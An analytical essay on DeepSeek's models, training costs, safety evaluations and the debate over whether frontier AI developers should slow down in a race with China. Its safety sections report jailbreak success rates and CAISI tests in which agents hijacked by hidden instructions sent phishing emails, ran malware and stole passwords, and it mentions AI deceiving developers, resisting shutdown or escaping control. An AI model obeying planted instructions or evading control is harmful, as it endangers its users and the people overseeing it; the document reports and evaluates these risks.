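*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained its model, starting from the base version of V3, on problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program could check. The model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and training reinforced those that scored above the average. DeepSeek gave it no examples of good reasoning. Over 10,400 training steps, its score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions also grew longer and included more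 checks of earlier steps.

The output of this first version, R1-Zero, was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. DeepSeek therefore also trained the final R1 on about 800,000 written examples and rewarded it for being helpful and harmless.

R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 79.2% for o1, and the two were about equal in programming contests. R1 was weaker on short factual questions, where it got 30.1% right and o1 got 47.0%. DeepSeek had thus matched some of o1's abilities within weeks of o1's full release.

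| Release | Date | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | 26 December 2024 | General-purpose model, trained with unusually little computing time |
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | Reasoning model, close to o1 in mathematics and coding |
| R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | Update of R1 |
| V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | DeepSeek's best performer in the US government's tests that September |
| V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | First DeepSeek model to reason while using tools |

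DeepSeek (2025) claimed that V3.2 performed at the level of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. It also claimed that a variant, V3.2-Speciale, rivalled Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released two weeks earlier.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training V3 cost $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pretraining took almost all of those hours and ran for just under two months on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. Training R1 took another 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same price.

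The chip time reported for V3 is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates from the model's design that training should have taken about 2.5 million hours. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B performed no better than V3, though it took 30.84 million hours on the more powerful H100, 11 times V3's reported figure.

The $5.6 million figure for V3 covers only the official training run. DeepSeek acknowledged that it left out earlier research and experiments, and the calculation also omits salaries and chip purchases. The figure for R1 leaves out the cost of V3, on which R1 was built, and of earlier trials on a smaller model. Judging whether a new rival could afford to reach the frontier requires the cost of the whole programme, which DeepSeek has not published.

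American developers' costs were also falling. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that V3's cost roughly matched the usual decline in the cost of a given level of capability.

### The reaction in January 2025

Within a week of R1's release, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting its value by nearly $600 billion, the largest one-day loss for any American company up to then. Many investors thought competing at the frontier cost $5.6 million and concluded that developers would need far fewer chips.

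President Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry. Italy soon blocked DeepSeek's app over its handling of personal data, and Australia and Taiwan barred it from government devices. Sam Altman praised R1 and wrote that OpenAI would bring forward some releases. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a team hurries when it learns that a rival is close behind. A follower's progress can therefore make the leader less cautious well before the follower overtakes it.

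### Did DeepSeek distil OpenAI's models?

Later that week OpenAI told the Financial Times it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, which OpenAI's terms of use forbid. OpenAI did not publish the evidence, and it had an obvious interest in suggesting that a cheaper competitor had copied its work. In 2026, American security agencies also accused DeepSeek, among others, of distillation.

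Guo and colleagues write that DeepSeek pretrained V3 on ordinary web pages and e-books. They concede that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from those models indirectly. But they say DeepSeek did not include these answers on purpose. Their statement is about pretraining and does not rule out every later use of OpenAI's outputs.

Distillation is a weaker explanation for R1's reasoning. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, so DeepSeek could not simply have collected it. R1-Zero also learned from whether its own final answers were right. Answers from OpenAI's models could still have made V3 a better starting point for R1, and DeepSeek benefited from knowing that a reasoning model was possible, because o1 already existed.

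### How easily R1 produced harmful answers

Guo and colleagues published the R1 paper in Nature in September 2025 with a detailed safety report. DeepSeek wrote 1,120 test questions in Chinese and English on subjects from discrimination to terrorism and cybercrime. It also combined questions from this set with 2,232 jailbreak templates. DeepSeek used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge the answers, and in a sample, GPT-4o's verdicts matched people's more than 95% of the time.

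| Model | Unsafe answers to plain questions | Unsafe answers with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| V3 alone | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 9.0% | 12.1% |

The filter is part of DeepSeek's own service. It compares each user's message with a list of keywords and sends suspicious conversations to V3, which checks them against written safety standards. The service can then withdraw the answer. With the filter on, R1 was safer against jailbreaks than any American model in the test, mostly because the service refused 87.3% of the jailbroken questions.

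Someone who downloads R1 gets no such protection unless they build it themselves, which DeepSeek recommends. R1 and V3 share a base model, yet jailbreaks worked far more often on R1. DeepSeek's later training evidently improved R1's reasoning without making it as resistant to manipulation as V3.

DeepSeek had a reason to present R1 as safe, so its own figure of 85.9% is credible. A US government tester with the opposite interest found a similar result. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When the testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department and had instructions under Trump's AI Action Plan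 to evaluate Chinese models. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates".

The 94% applies to the downloaded model, not to DeepSeek's service. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the weights on its own computers. When CAISI measured safeguards in its 2026 tests, it left the American companies' filters on. If it also did so in 2025, part of the difference between 94% and 8% comes from comparing a model without a service's filters to services that had them.

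Cisco, which sells AI security products, had run a smaller test with University of Pennsylvania researchers in January 2025. All 50 of their harmful prompts worked on R1, compared with 96% on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 26% on a preview version of o1. An American open-weight model was therefore almost as easy to misuse as R1.

CAISI also tested whether hidden instructions could hijack an agent. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole users' passwords, so someone using such an agent could cause harm unintentionally.

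A high rate of unsafe answers shows that a model will try to help with something harmful, but not that its help would be useful. DeepSeek's safety report also included no tests for loss of control, such as whether R1 would deceive its developers or resist being shut down. These tests therefore provide little evidence of how careful DeepSeek was about the danger that worries Amodei most.

DeepSeek appears to have disclosed less about its later models. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026 covered capabilities and price but not safeguards, and the Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek an F for safety policies that July. In November 2026 DeepSeek opened more functions of its app to outside developers, including one it calls "model safety", but developers who run the weights themselves can still leave it out.

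Z.ai, another Chinese open-weight developer, has done better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that no publicly available attack hijacked GLM-5.2. The model also refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak, though it never refused to build working attacks when the request did not sound malicious. R1's weakness was therefore not an inevitable result of publishing weights.

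### Was the American lead about to disappear?

Many people took R1 as proof that the American lead was so small that any restraint would lose it. If DeepSeek had kept catching up at the pace R1 seemed to show, it should have reached the frontier in 2026. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was only about two months behind the frontier that April, but CAISI measured a gap of eight months.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
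|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 97% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 90% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 79% |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 78% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 71% |

The gap was widest on the last three tests, which DeepSeek had not featured in its own report. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, so the gap is less likely to reflect CAISI's interest in finding one.

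CAISI rated V4 Pro as about equal to GPT-5, the level DeepSeek had claimed for V3.2 almost five months earlier. That claim was probably premature, at least on CAISI's broader set of tests. Anyone who had planned a slowdown around DeepSeek's announcements would have greatly underestimated the lead.

DeepSeek said that V4.1-Flash, a smaller model it released in September, beat Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on several tests, and Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on some, according to China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026) reported DeepSeek's claim that an October update was faster and scored higher still.

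By then DeepSeek had lost its clear lead among Chinese developers. When its V4 Pro came out, it was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested. Two months later, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model in the world, and in early December Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's index. A careful American company therefore can't watch DeepSeek alone to estimate how quickly rivals would catch up, because if one rival falls behind, another may take its place.

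Although DeepSeek did not overtake the leaders in the nearly two years after R1, those leaders were racing for almost all of that time. This shows that a company could keep its lead by continuing, but leaves open whether it could do so through a year-long pause. CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek was eight months behind suggests that such a pause would be risky unless the follower slowed down too.

The evidence supports the fear of losing influence better than the fear of losing the lead. NIST found that downloads of DeepSeek's models on model-sharing sites rose by nearly 1,000% between January and late 2025. In November 2026, 鉅亨網's *#DeepSeek 新聞*, a Taiwanese news page, reported that almost 90% of American companies' spending on open-source AI went to Chinese models. Chinese companies won those customers while trailing American companies that were developing at full speed. They won them with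 models that were cheap and free to modify, so racing ahead with closed models would not necessarily win the customers back.

### Would a slower leader have meant a slower DeepSeek?

DeepSeek's success can also support the opposite conclusion. If the company depended on American research, chips and possibly model outputs, a slower leader would have slowed its progress too. In that case, one would expect DeepSeek to still need them for its newest models in 2026.

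The evidence is strongest for chips. Before V3's release, Liang had said that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips and had never been money. In November 2026 the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue published Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. A model begins training with random numbers, and traces of them survive in the finished weights. DePue searched for the hardware that would reproduce those traces. The traces in V3 matched Nvidia's older Hopper generation, which includes the H800, and those in both V4 models matched Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The method also correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it.

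The match shows how DeepSeek created the starting weights. It makes training on Blackwell chips likely but does not prove it, and it cannot show where the chips were or whether anyone broke export rules. DePue estimates that V4 Pro needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips for two to three months. He assumes a price of $70,000 per chip, so buying them would cost $140 million to $175 million, and V3's $5.6 million looks even less like the cost of competing at the frontier. In November, 钛媒体's *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？* reported that DeepSeek had since raised 105.5 billion yuan, roughly $15 billion.

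DeepSeek may come to rely less on Nvidia. On 1 December 2026 it published code for running V4.1 on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to 鉅亨網. The code is for serving a finished model, and serving is easier to move to other chips than training.

DeepSeek depends on American chips, but Nvidia would still be making them if Anthropic or OpenAI slowed down, so that dependence alone would not make DeepSeek slow down too. A leader's slowdown can only hold a follower back by giving it fewer new methods and outputs to learn from, and less proof of what can be done.

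R1's training built on American work on step-by-step reasoning and on rewarding models for good answers, much of it published by Google and OpenAI. DeepSeek's researchers added ideas of their own, including the method that compares each solution with the average of its group and a design that reduces the memory a model needs while running. V3 took far less chip time to train than Llama 3.1, so DeepSeek was not simply repeating what an American company had done. DeepSeek also published its methods and weights, which American developers could then study.

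Nobody has measured how much of DeepSeek's progress came from diffusion and how much from its own research. In Gan's calibration, diffusion supplies 81% of a follower's initial progress, but DeepSeek's record suggests that its own research could carry it further than the remaining 19% implies. DeepSeek would probably have progressed somewhat more slowly if the leader had slowed down. However, DeepSeek released R1 only four months after OpenAI previewed o1, and a pause that began just after the preview would have come too late to hide that reasoning models worked.

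### Does the lack of a catastrophe show that weak safeguards are harmless?

Anyone has been able to download R1 since January 2025, and no known catastrophe has resulted. Some people conclude that careless rivals are less dangerous than those who argue against slowing down assume. If so, the more capable open-weight models of 2026 should have been harmless too, and so far no one has publicly traced a catastrophe to DeepSeek's later models.

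Going 22 months without a catastrophe rules out only a high level of risk. Suppose R1 had carried a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each month, an illustrative figure that most people would consider intolerable. The chance of seeing none in 22 months would still be about 80% (0.99²²). If the monthly risk had been 10%, that chance would be only about 10%, so a risk that high is unlikely.

R1 may also have been harmless because it was too weak to do great damage, however willingly it answered. In the break-even condition, the difference between the rival's risk and the careful developer's counts against slowing down. When models are too weak to cause a catastrophe, both risks are close to zero and so is the difference, even if one developer has excellent safeguards and the other has none. This is good evidence that a leader could have paused in early 2025 without much danger from R1 itself.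 It is much weaker evidence about a pause in late 2026, when people could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had been public for only a month and had matched Claude Mythos 5 in Britain's hacking tests.

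## What if the rival is an adversarial government?

The evidence about DeepSeek is mostly about carelessness, such as how readily its models would help a criminal. But many Americans who oppose slowing down think Chinese developers may well keep control of their AI, and fear that the Chinese Communist Party will then use it to dominate other countries and make its own rule permanent.

### Careless and hostile rivals

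A hostile rival deliberately does harm with AI that obeys it, which is a different danger from a careless rival accidentally losing control of its AI or letting a criminal misuse it. Amodei distinguished between these dangers in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not Be Mature Enough for Advanced AI* reports that he listed "autonomy risks" separately from "misuse for seizing power".

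By September, Amodei had combined the two concerns in a single sentence, which Bauschard (2026) quotes in *The Race to What?*. He wrote that projects associated with the Communist Party would run the alignment risks that American companies were carefully preventing. Even if those projects avoided the risks, he added, they would be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies".

The rival's risk in the break-even condition, r, includes both dangers. Leaving criminals aside, let ℓ be the chance that the rival loses control of its AI, and d the chance that a rival that keeps control uses the AI for domination. Then

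r = ℓ + (1 − ℓ)d

Suppose, for illustration, that ℓ is 30% and d is 20%. The total risk is then 44%, of which 14 points come from domination. If better safety research cut ℓ to 10%, the total would fall to 28%, but domination would account for 18 points, because the government would more often have AI it could use. Even perfect safety research would leave a risk of 20%. Sharing safety research with such a rival would therefore lower the total risk but make domination more likely. A rival's good safety record would do little to reassure someone who mainly fears domination.

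### From a lead in models to lasting power

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, comparable perhaps only with nuclear weapons. Authoritarian governments, he wrote, could use it to conquer the world and control everyone at home. A year later Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, told a House committee that AI systems reflect the societies that build them.

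Anthropic gave its fullest version in May 2026. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) contrasts a future in which democracies have a commanding lead, perhaps 12 to 24 months, with one in which China has caught up or moved ahead. Taken together with Amodei's essays, it gets from a better model to lasting power in four steps:

1. AI that does AI research turns a small lead into a growing one. In the column *The AI danger that matters most?*, Thiessen (2026) writes that the United States could always have matched Soviet missiles by building more. The column contrasts this with a warning from Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, that a country might never recover a lost lead in AI, because the new leader's technology would keep getting better.
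2. The government that controls the best model puts it to military use "in weeks, not years". If a Chinese company had built a model like Claude Mythos first, Anthropic argues, the Party could have used it to break into critical American infrastructure.
3. The advantage becomes too large to defend against. In January Amodei imagined a "country" of 50 million AI geniuses that could take ten actions for every one a human government took. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* quotes his warnings about swarms of millions or billions of armed drones, and about AI able to compromise any computer system in the world.
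4. The regime stops depending on people to enforce its rule. Dictators have always needed police and soldiers, who can refuse orders. AI could do the watching and much of the coercion instead.

The final step is the main reason to expect such power to last. A dictatorship can't end in the usual ways if rival countries are too far behind to resist and nobody inside the regime can refuse to serve it. A hostile rival would deliberately try to make its victory irreversible, though a careless rival's accident might be irreversible too.

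Amodei concluded in January that democracies must "match and outclass" autocracies militarily, a view that Current Affairs calls childlike and Manichean. In September he argued from the same reasoning that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead the Chinese Communist Party's projects. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra puts that lead at six to nine months in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*. He thinks it would be closer to 18 months if Chinese companies could not distil American models.

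### Which lead, and for how long?

Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei asserts the rest of the argument without demonstrating it. One country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while the other has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. In Bauschard's view, a lead matters if it lets one side do something the other cannot counter, holds outside benchmarks, and lasts beyond the next model release.

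Weapons also need minerals, factories, energy, engineers and supply lines. Bauschard cites estimates that the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China, though definitions vary. The importance of industry counts both for and against Amodei. In January 2025 he argued that even with equal AI, China could direct more talent and money to military uses and combine them with its large industrial base. If so, a modest American lead in models would not be enough to protect the United States, and losing that lead would matter less than he suggests.

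In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes that militaries would adopt AI quickly. He has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, and all of them took a long time to spread. Electricity changed armies over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than striking new weapons. Ding also doubts that China would adopt AI faster than the US. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, even though China has large cloud companies.

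One reader replied that Ding dismisses the chance of AI improving massively in a short time. The complaint is fair, since AI now does much of the work of building its successors. But faster AI research doesn't speed up the construction of drone factories. A lead would matter soonest in hacking, which needs no factory and where Chhabra says a lead of six to nine months really matters.

Even if the rival is an adversarial government, frontier AI also helps defenders. With access to Mythos, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Ding grants that Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might give Beijing early access to what such a model finds, but points out that the rules are vague about who must report what.

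American companies have already led China by several months, and this has not let the United States dominate China. The United States may have exploited its lead less than a hostile government would. Still, with today's models, a Chinese lead of the same length probably wouldn't let China dominate the United States either. The fear of a Chinese lead depends on the assumption that a few months will matter far more once AI can improve itself.

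A government can use older AI models to watch and repress its own citizens. According to Anthropic, the Chinese Communist Party already does this in Xinjiang, with facial recognition, biometric data and monitored communications. A better model would make such surveillance cheaper and more thorough, but China doesn't have to lead the world in AI to have one that is good enough. An American slowdown might therefore have little effect on the Party's hold on power, even if it changed the military balance.

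Ding thinks it is a big leap to conclude that China keeping pace in AI would lead to lasting repression around the world, and compares that reasoning to the old belief that the internet would spread democracy. R Street Institute's *AI, free speech, and America's real advantage over China* goes further and argues that better AI encourages people to ask questions and notice contradictions, which authoritarian governments hate. That might be true of a chatbot open to everyone, but a government can restrict the chatbot while still using AI for surveillance.

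### Would China accept a decisive American lead?

The larger the lead Americans seek, the more reason China has to stop them. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Beijing might act before an American advantage in AI became durable. If Beijing believed American companies were close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort.

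Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) develop this worry in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They argue that a country racing to superintelligence runs three risks:

- **Defeat.** At most one country can win, and it may not be the United States.
- **War.** The race could provoke a conflict, possibly a nuclear one.
- **Loss of control.** AI far more intelligent than people could escape them altogether, whichever country built it.

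War could start in several ways. Governments, especially weaker ones that are losing ground, might let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating a launch. Nobody can count AI capability the way spies count missiles and planes, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win. A government might also attack early if it feared its rival's AI would soon be able to find its submarines or shoot down its missiles.

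Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that last possibility. Many politicians still regard superintelligence as science fiction, and China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. China's claim to Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, makes matters worse.

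They also answer Aschenbrenner, who wanted the United States to have a "healthy lead" so that it could give up part of it to make its AI safe, then use the rest to oversee an international safety regime. His plan assumes that China would not attack first, and that the United States could then intimidate it, or disarm it and overthrow its government, with acceptable consequences. It also assumes that the US government would care about the safety regime. They write that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned.

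They see little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence, and worry that American talk of a race could start one. Public behaviour is weak evidence of a government's secret plans. A country could also take the lead without seeking superintelligence, by continuing ordinary commercial development after the leader stopped. Their account of war still matters because the break-even condition counts the harm if the rival wins, but not the harm if the rival starts a war because it expects to lose.

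### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes to use this fear to hold both countries back. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. Under what they call mutual assured AI malfunction, a country that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals could begin by covertly interfering with training, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres if those methods failed.

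The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate. If the threat worked, a country could slow down without surrendering to a hostile rival, because it would need only the means to disable the rival's AI, not better AI of its own.

The main criticism is that the threat may not be believable. Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks would work, and they find it hard to imagine a country going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless.

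Whether sabotage is worth the risk of war depends partly on how likely the threatening government thinks the rival is to achieve domination. Suppose sabotage has a 40% chance of stopping the rival and a 10% chance of starting a war. If the government puts the chance of domination at 50%, sabotage cuts it by 20 percentage points (0.4 × 0.5) and is worth the risk as long as war would be less than twice as bad as domination. If the government puts the chance at only 5%, sabotage cuts it by two points and is worth the risk only if war would be less than a fifth as bad as domination.

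The threat is thus most believable when the danger is obvious, but by then the rival's AI may be able to defend itself. Governments also need to know when a rival has come too close to superintelligence, which is hard when nobody can measure AI capability well. Eventually, better methods may let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, leaving no obvious data centre to attack.

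### When the developer's nationality matters

Bauschard finds a contradiction in Amodei's September essay. Amodei says in discussing safety that AI might escape human control, but he treats the same AI as a weapon that the state controls when he turns to China. Both outcomes are possible, but each makes the other less likely, because a government cannot dominate the world with AI that it does not control.

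Suppose the United States and China are equally likely to lose control of their AI, but if they keep control, the Chinese government has a 20% chance of using it for domination and the US government has a 5% chance. In the worked example, slowing down raised the rival's chance of arriving first by 30 percentage points and otherwise reduced risk by 2.5 points.

| Chance that either country loses control | Extra danger if China arrives first | Risk that slowing down adds |
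|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.5 points | 4.05 points |
| 44% | 8.4 points | 2.5 points |
| 80% | 3 points | 0.9 points |

With these figures, slowing down raises the total risk if the chance of losing control is below about 44%, and lowers it if the chance is higher. So people who agree completely about the Communist Party can disagree about slowing down because they disagree about alignment. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he believes people can build AI safely. In November he wrote that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise.

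The American figure is not zero either. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators at home. Amodei shares some of this concern. The Decoder reports that in his January essay, he asked democracies to use AI only in ways that would not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He worried that autonomous weapons would leave too few "fingers on the button", because a handful of people could command an army without anyone else's consent.

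RAND's "Freedom of Action" strategy would prepare the United States for either danger. As Clark (2026) summarises it in *Import AI 473*, the country would spend money now on safety research, better knowledge of rivals' AI and compute, technology for verifying agreements, and emergency plans. RAND still wants the United States to have a geopolitical advantage, but a government with these tools could change course if either danger proved real.

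### The view from Beijing

In his September essay, Amodei asked Washington to slow American companies and stop selling advanced chips to China. China's foreign ministry called the essay "fearmongering" (Linford, 2026, *Beijing calls the AI slowdown a Cold War playbook*). The commerce ministry called it further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The Chinese technology commentator Xiang Ligang noted that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead.

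History helps explain the suspicion. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* describes how China came to see science and technology as its rescue from foreign aggression and internal collapse. It also describes the Party's belief that society is inherently unstable and that the state must monitor and at times suppress it. Someone in Beijing could therefore have good reason to see American restrictions as a threat to China's survival, and someone in Washington could have good reason to see Chinese AI as a tool of repression.

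Some Chinese researchers make the same argument against slowing down, with Anthropic as the dangerous rival. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher. Liu expects AI to surpass his skills within a year. But he writes that other companies' models would develop even if he slacked off or held up training, so he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race".

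Liu especially does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, because he expects it to keep the benefits for a small minority. He likens that outcome to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, a comparison Zhang calls abhorrent. DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked Liu to remove it, and most comments from Chinese technologists supported him.

Zhang thinks analysts in Beijing misread Americans such as Amodei. They study company accounts and opinion polls for signs of a coordinated plot against China, and overlook the possibility that Amodei sincerely believes democracies must lead. Recognizing his sincerity would hardly reassure them, though, because he wants China to stay behind.

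Outsiders can at least compare the safeguards and accidents of two developers who call each other careless, but two governments that each fear domination by the other may both be right. An American slowdown would lessen China's fear of a decisive American lead, but Liu would still have some reason to continue, because some of the other companies he worries about are Chinese.

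## Does staying in the race raise the danger?

Liu keeps building AI at DeepSeek partly because he fears what Anthropic will do with it, and Amodei opposes an American pause partly because he fears what China will do. The argument against slowing down alone usually takes the rivals' speed as given. Critics reply that a careful developer helps to set that speed, and so adds to the danger it fears, in four ways:

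1. Its findings spread, so rivals reach the same capabilities sooner.
2. Its releases push rivals to hurry and to take fewer precautions.
3. It attracts money and people, which enlarges the whole field.
4. Its talk of a race leads governments to act as if there were one.

Even a small effect could make keeping pace the worse choice. In the first worked example, the total risk was 22% if the careful developer kept pace and 22.5% if it slowed down. Suppose keeping pace left everyone less time for safety work, which raised the developer's own risk and its rival's by one percentage point each. The total risk if it kept pace would then be 23%, higher than if it slowed down.

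### Companies founded to be safer

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI. He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email, which became public in Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, is an early version of the argument against holding back, with Google as the distrusted rival. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI that December.

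In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said that if a careful project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing and help that project. But when some of its researchers became alarmed at its pace, they left and founded Anthropic in 2021, and the two companies have competed ever since. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, founded xAI in 2023, the same year he signed the pause letter, saying that an AI built to seek the truth would be safer.

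Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014, was well ahead when Altman wrote his email. It now competes with three companies whose founders distrusted an existing developer, and one of them, xAI, has the worst safety record of the large American developers. A founder's worries about safety are evidently a poor guide to how the company will behave later. Google would probably have faced competition anyway, since Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu already had AI labs, but perhaps not so soon.

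### What their findings and releases did

Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. In January 2020, an OpenAI group that included Jared Kaplan and Amodei, who both later moved to Anthropic, published measurements showing that language models improve predictably with more data, parameters and compute. These results gave other developers good reason to expect that larger models would repay their cost.

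| Release | What others did next |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, June 2020) | Within about a year, Huawei, South Korea's Naver and a Beijing institute announced language models with more parameters |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI, November 2022) | Google announced its chatbot Bard in February 2023, and Baidu presented Ernie Bot in March |
| Claude Code, a programming agent (Anthropic, February 2025) | OpenAI released a similar tool in April, and Google did so in June |

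The order of events doesn't prove that one release caused the next, because several companies were already working on similar products. The evidence that Google was responding to ChatGPT is much stronger. Google had shown a chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but had been slow to release it, partly out of concern for its reputation. Three weeks after ChatGPT came out, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". In January 2023 the newspaper described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI, and to speed up its reviews.

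Satya Nadella of Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, said of Google in February that he wanted people to know "that we made them dance". Google opened Bard to the public in March. Bloomberg reported in April that a manager had overruled staff who judged that Bard wasn't ready. Google merged its two main AI laboratories the same month.

ChatGPT therefore made a rival faster and more willing to take risks. But the episode also supports the argument against holding back, because Anthropic had kept Claude off the market that year and the rush began anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

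Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally did not publish work on capabilities, because it did not want to speed up progress. Keeping methods private slows their spread, but competitors can still see what is possible from a product on sale and train their own models on its outputs. By 2025 Anthropic was releasing products that others hurried to match.

### Money and people

Anthropic has used the prospect of a race to raise money. In 2023, according to TechCrunch, it told investors that companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #86* that Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 was the largest ever and the first by a company devoted solely to AI.

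Some of that $81 billion would otherwise have gone to other AI developers, so Anthropic took that part from its rivals without increasing total investment in AI. The rest was new money for AI, and nobody knows how large each part was. A successful offering also makes it easier for the next AI company to raise money.

Staff who learn to build frontier models can also leave and compete. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, so OpenAI's recruiting and training helped create three competitors.

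### An experiment on falling behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han paired people recruited online and had each run a company in a race. In every round, a player chose Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more right away. Each game lasted at least five rounds, and every round after that had a 20% chance of being the last.

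The player who had gone further won 100 points, and players who tied split them. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

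Of 471 people recruited, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and a separate test of their willingness to take risks did not predict their choices.

The result in the title comes from an unplanned analysis. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34%. For a player otherwise equally likely to choose either, that would raise the chance of choosing Unsafe from 50% to 57%.

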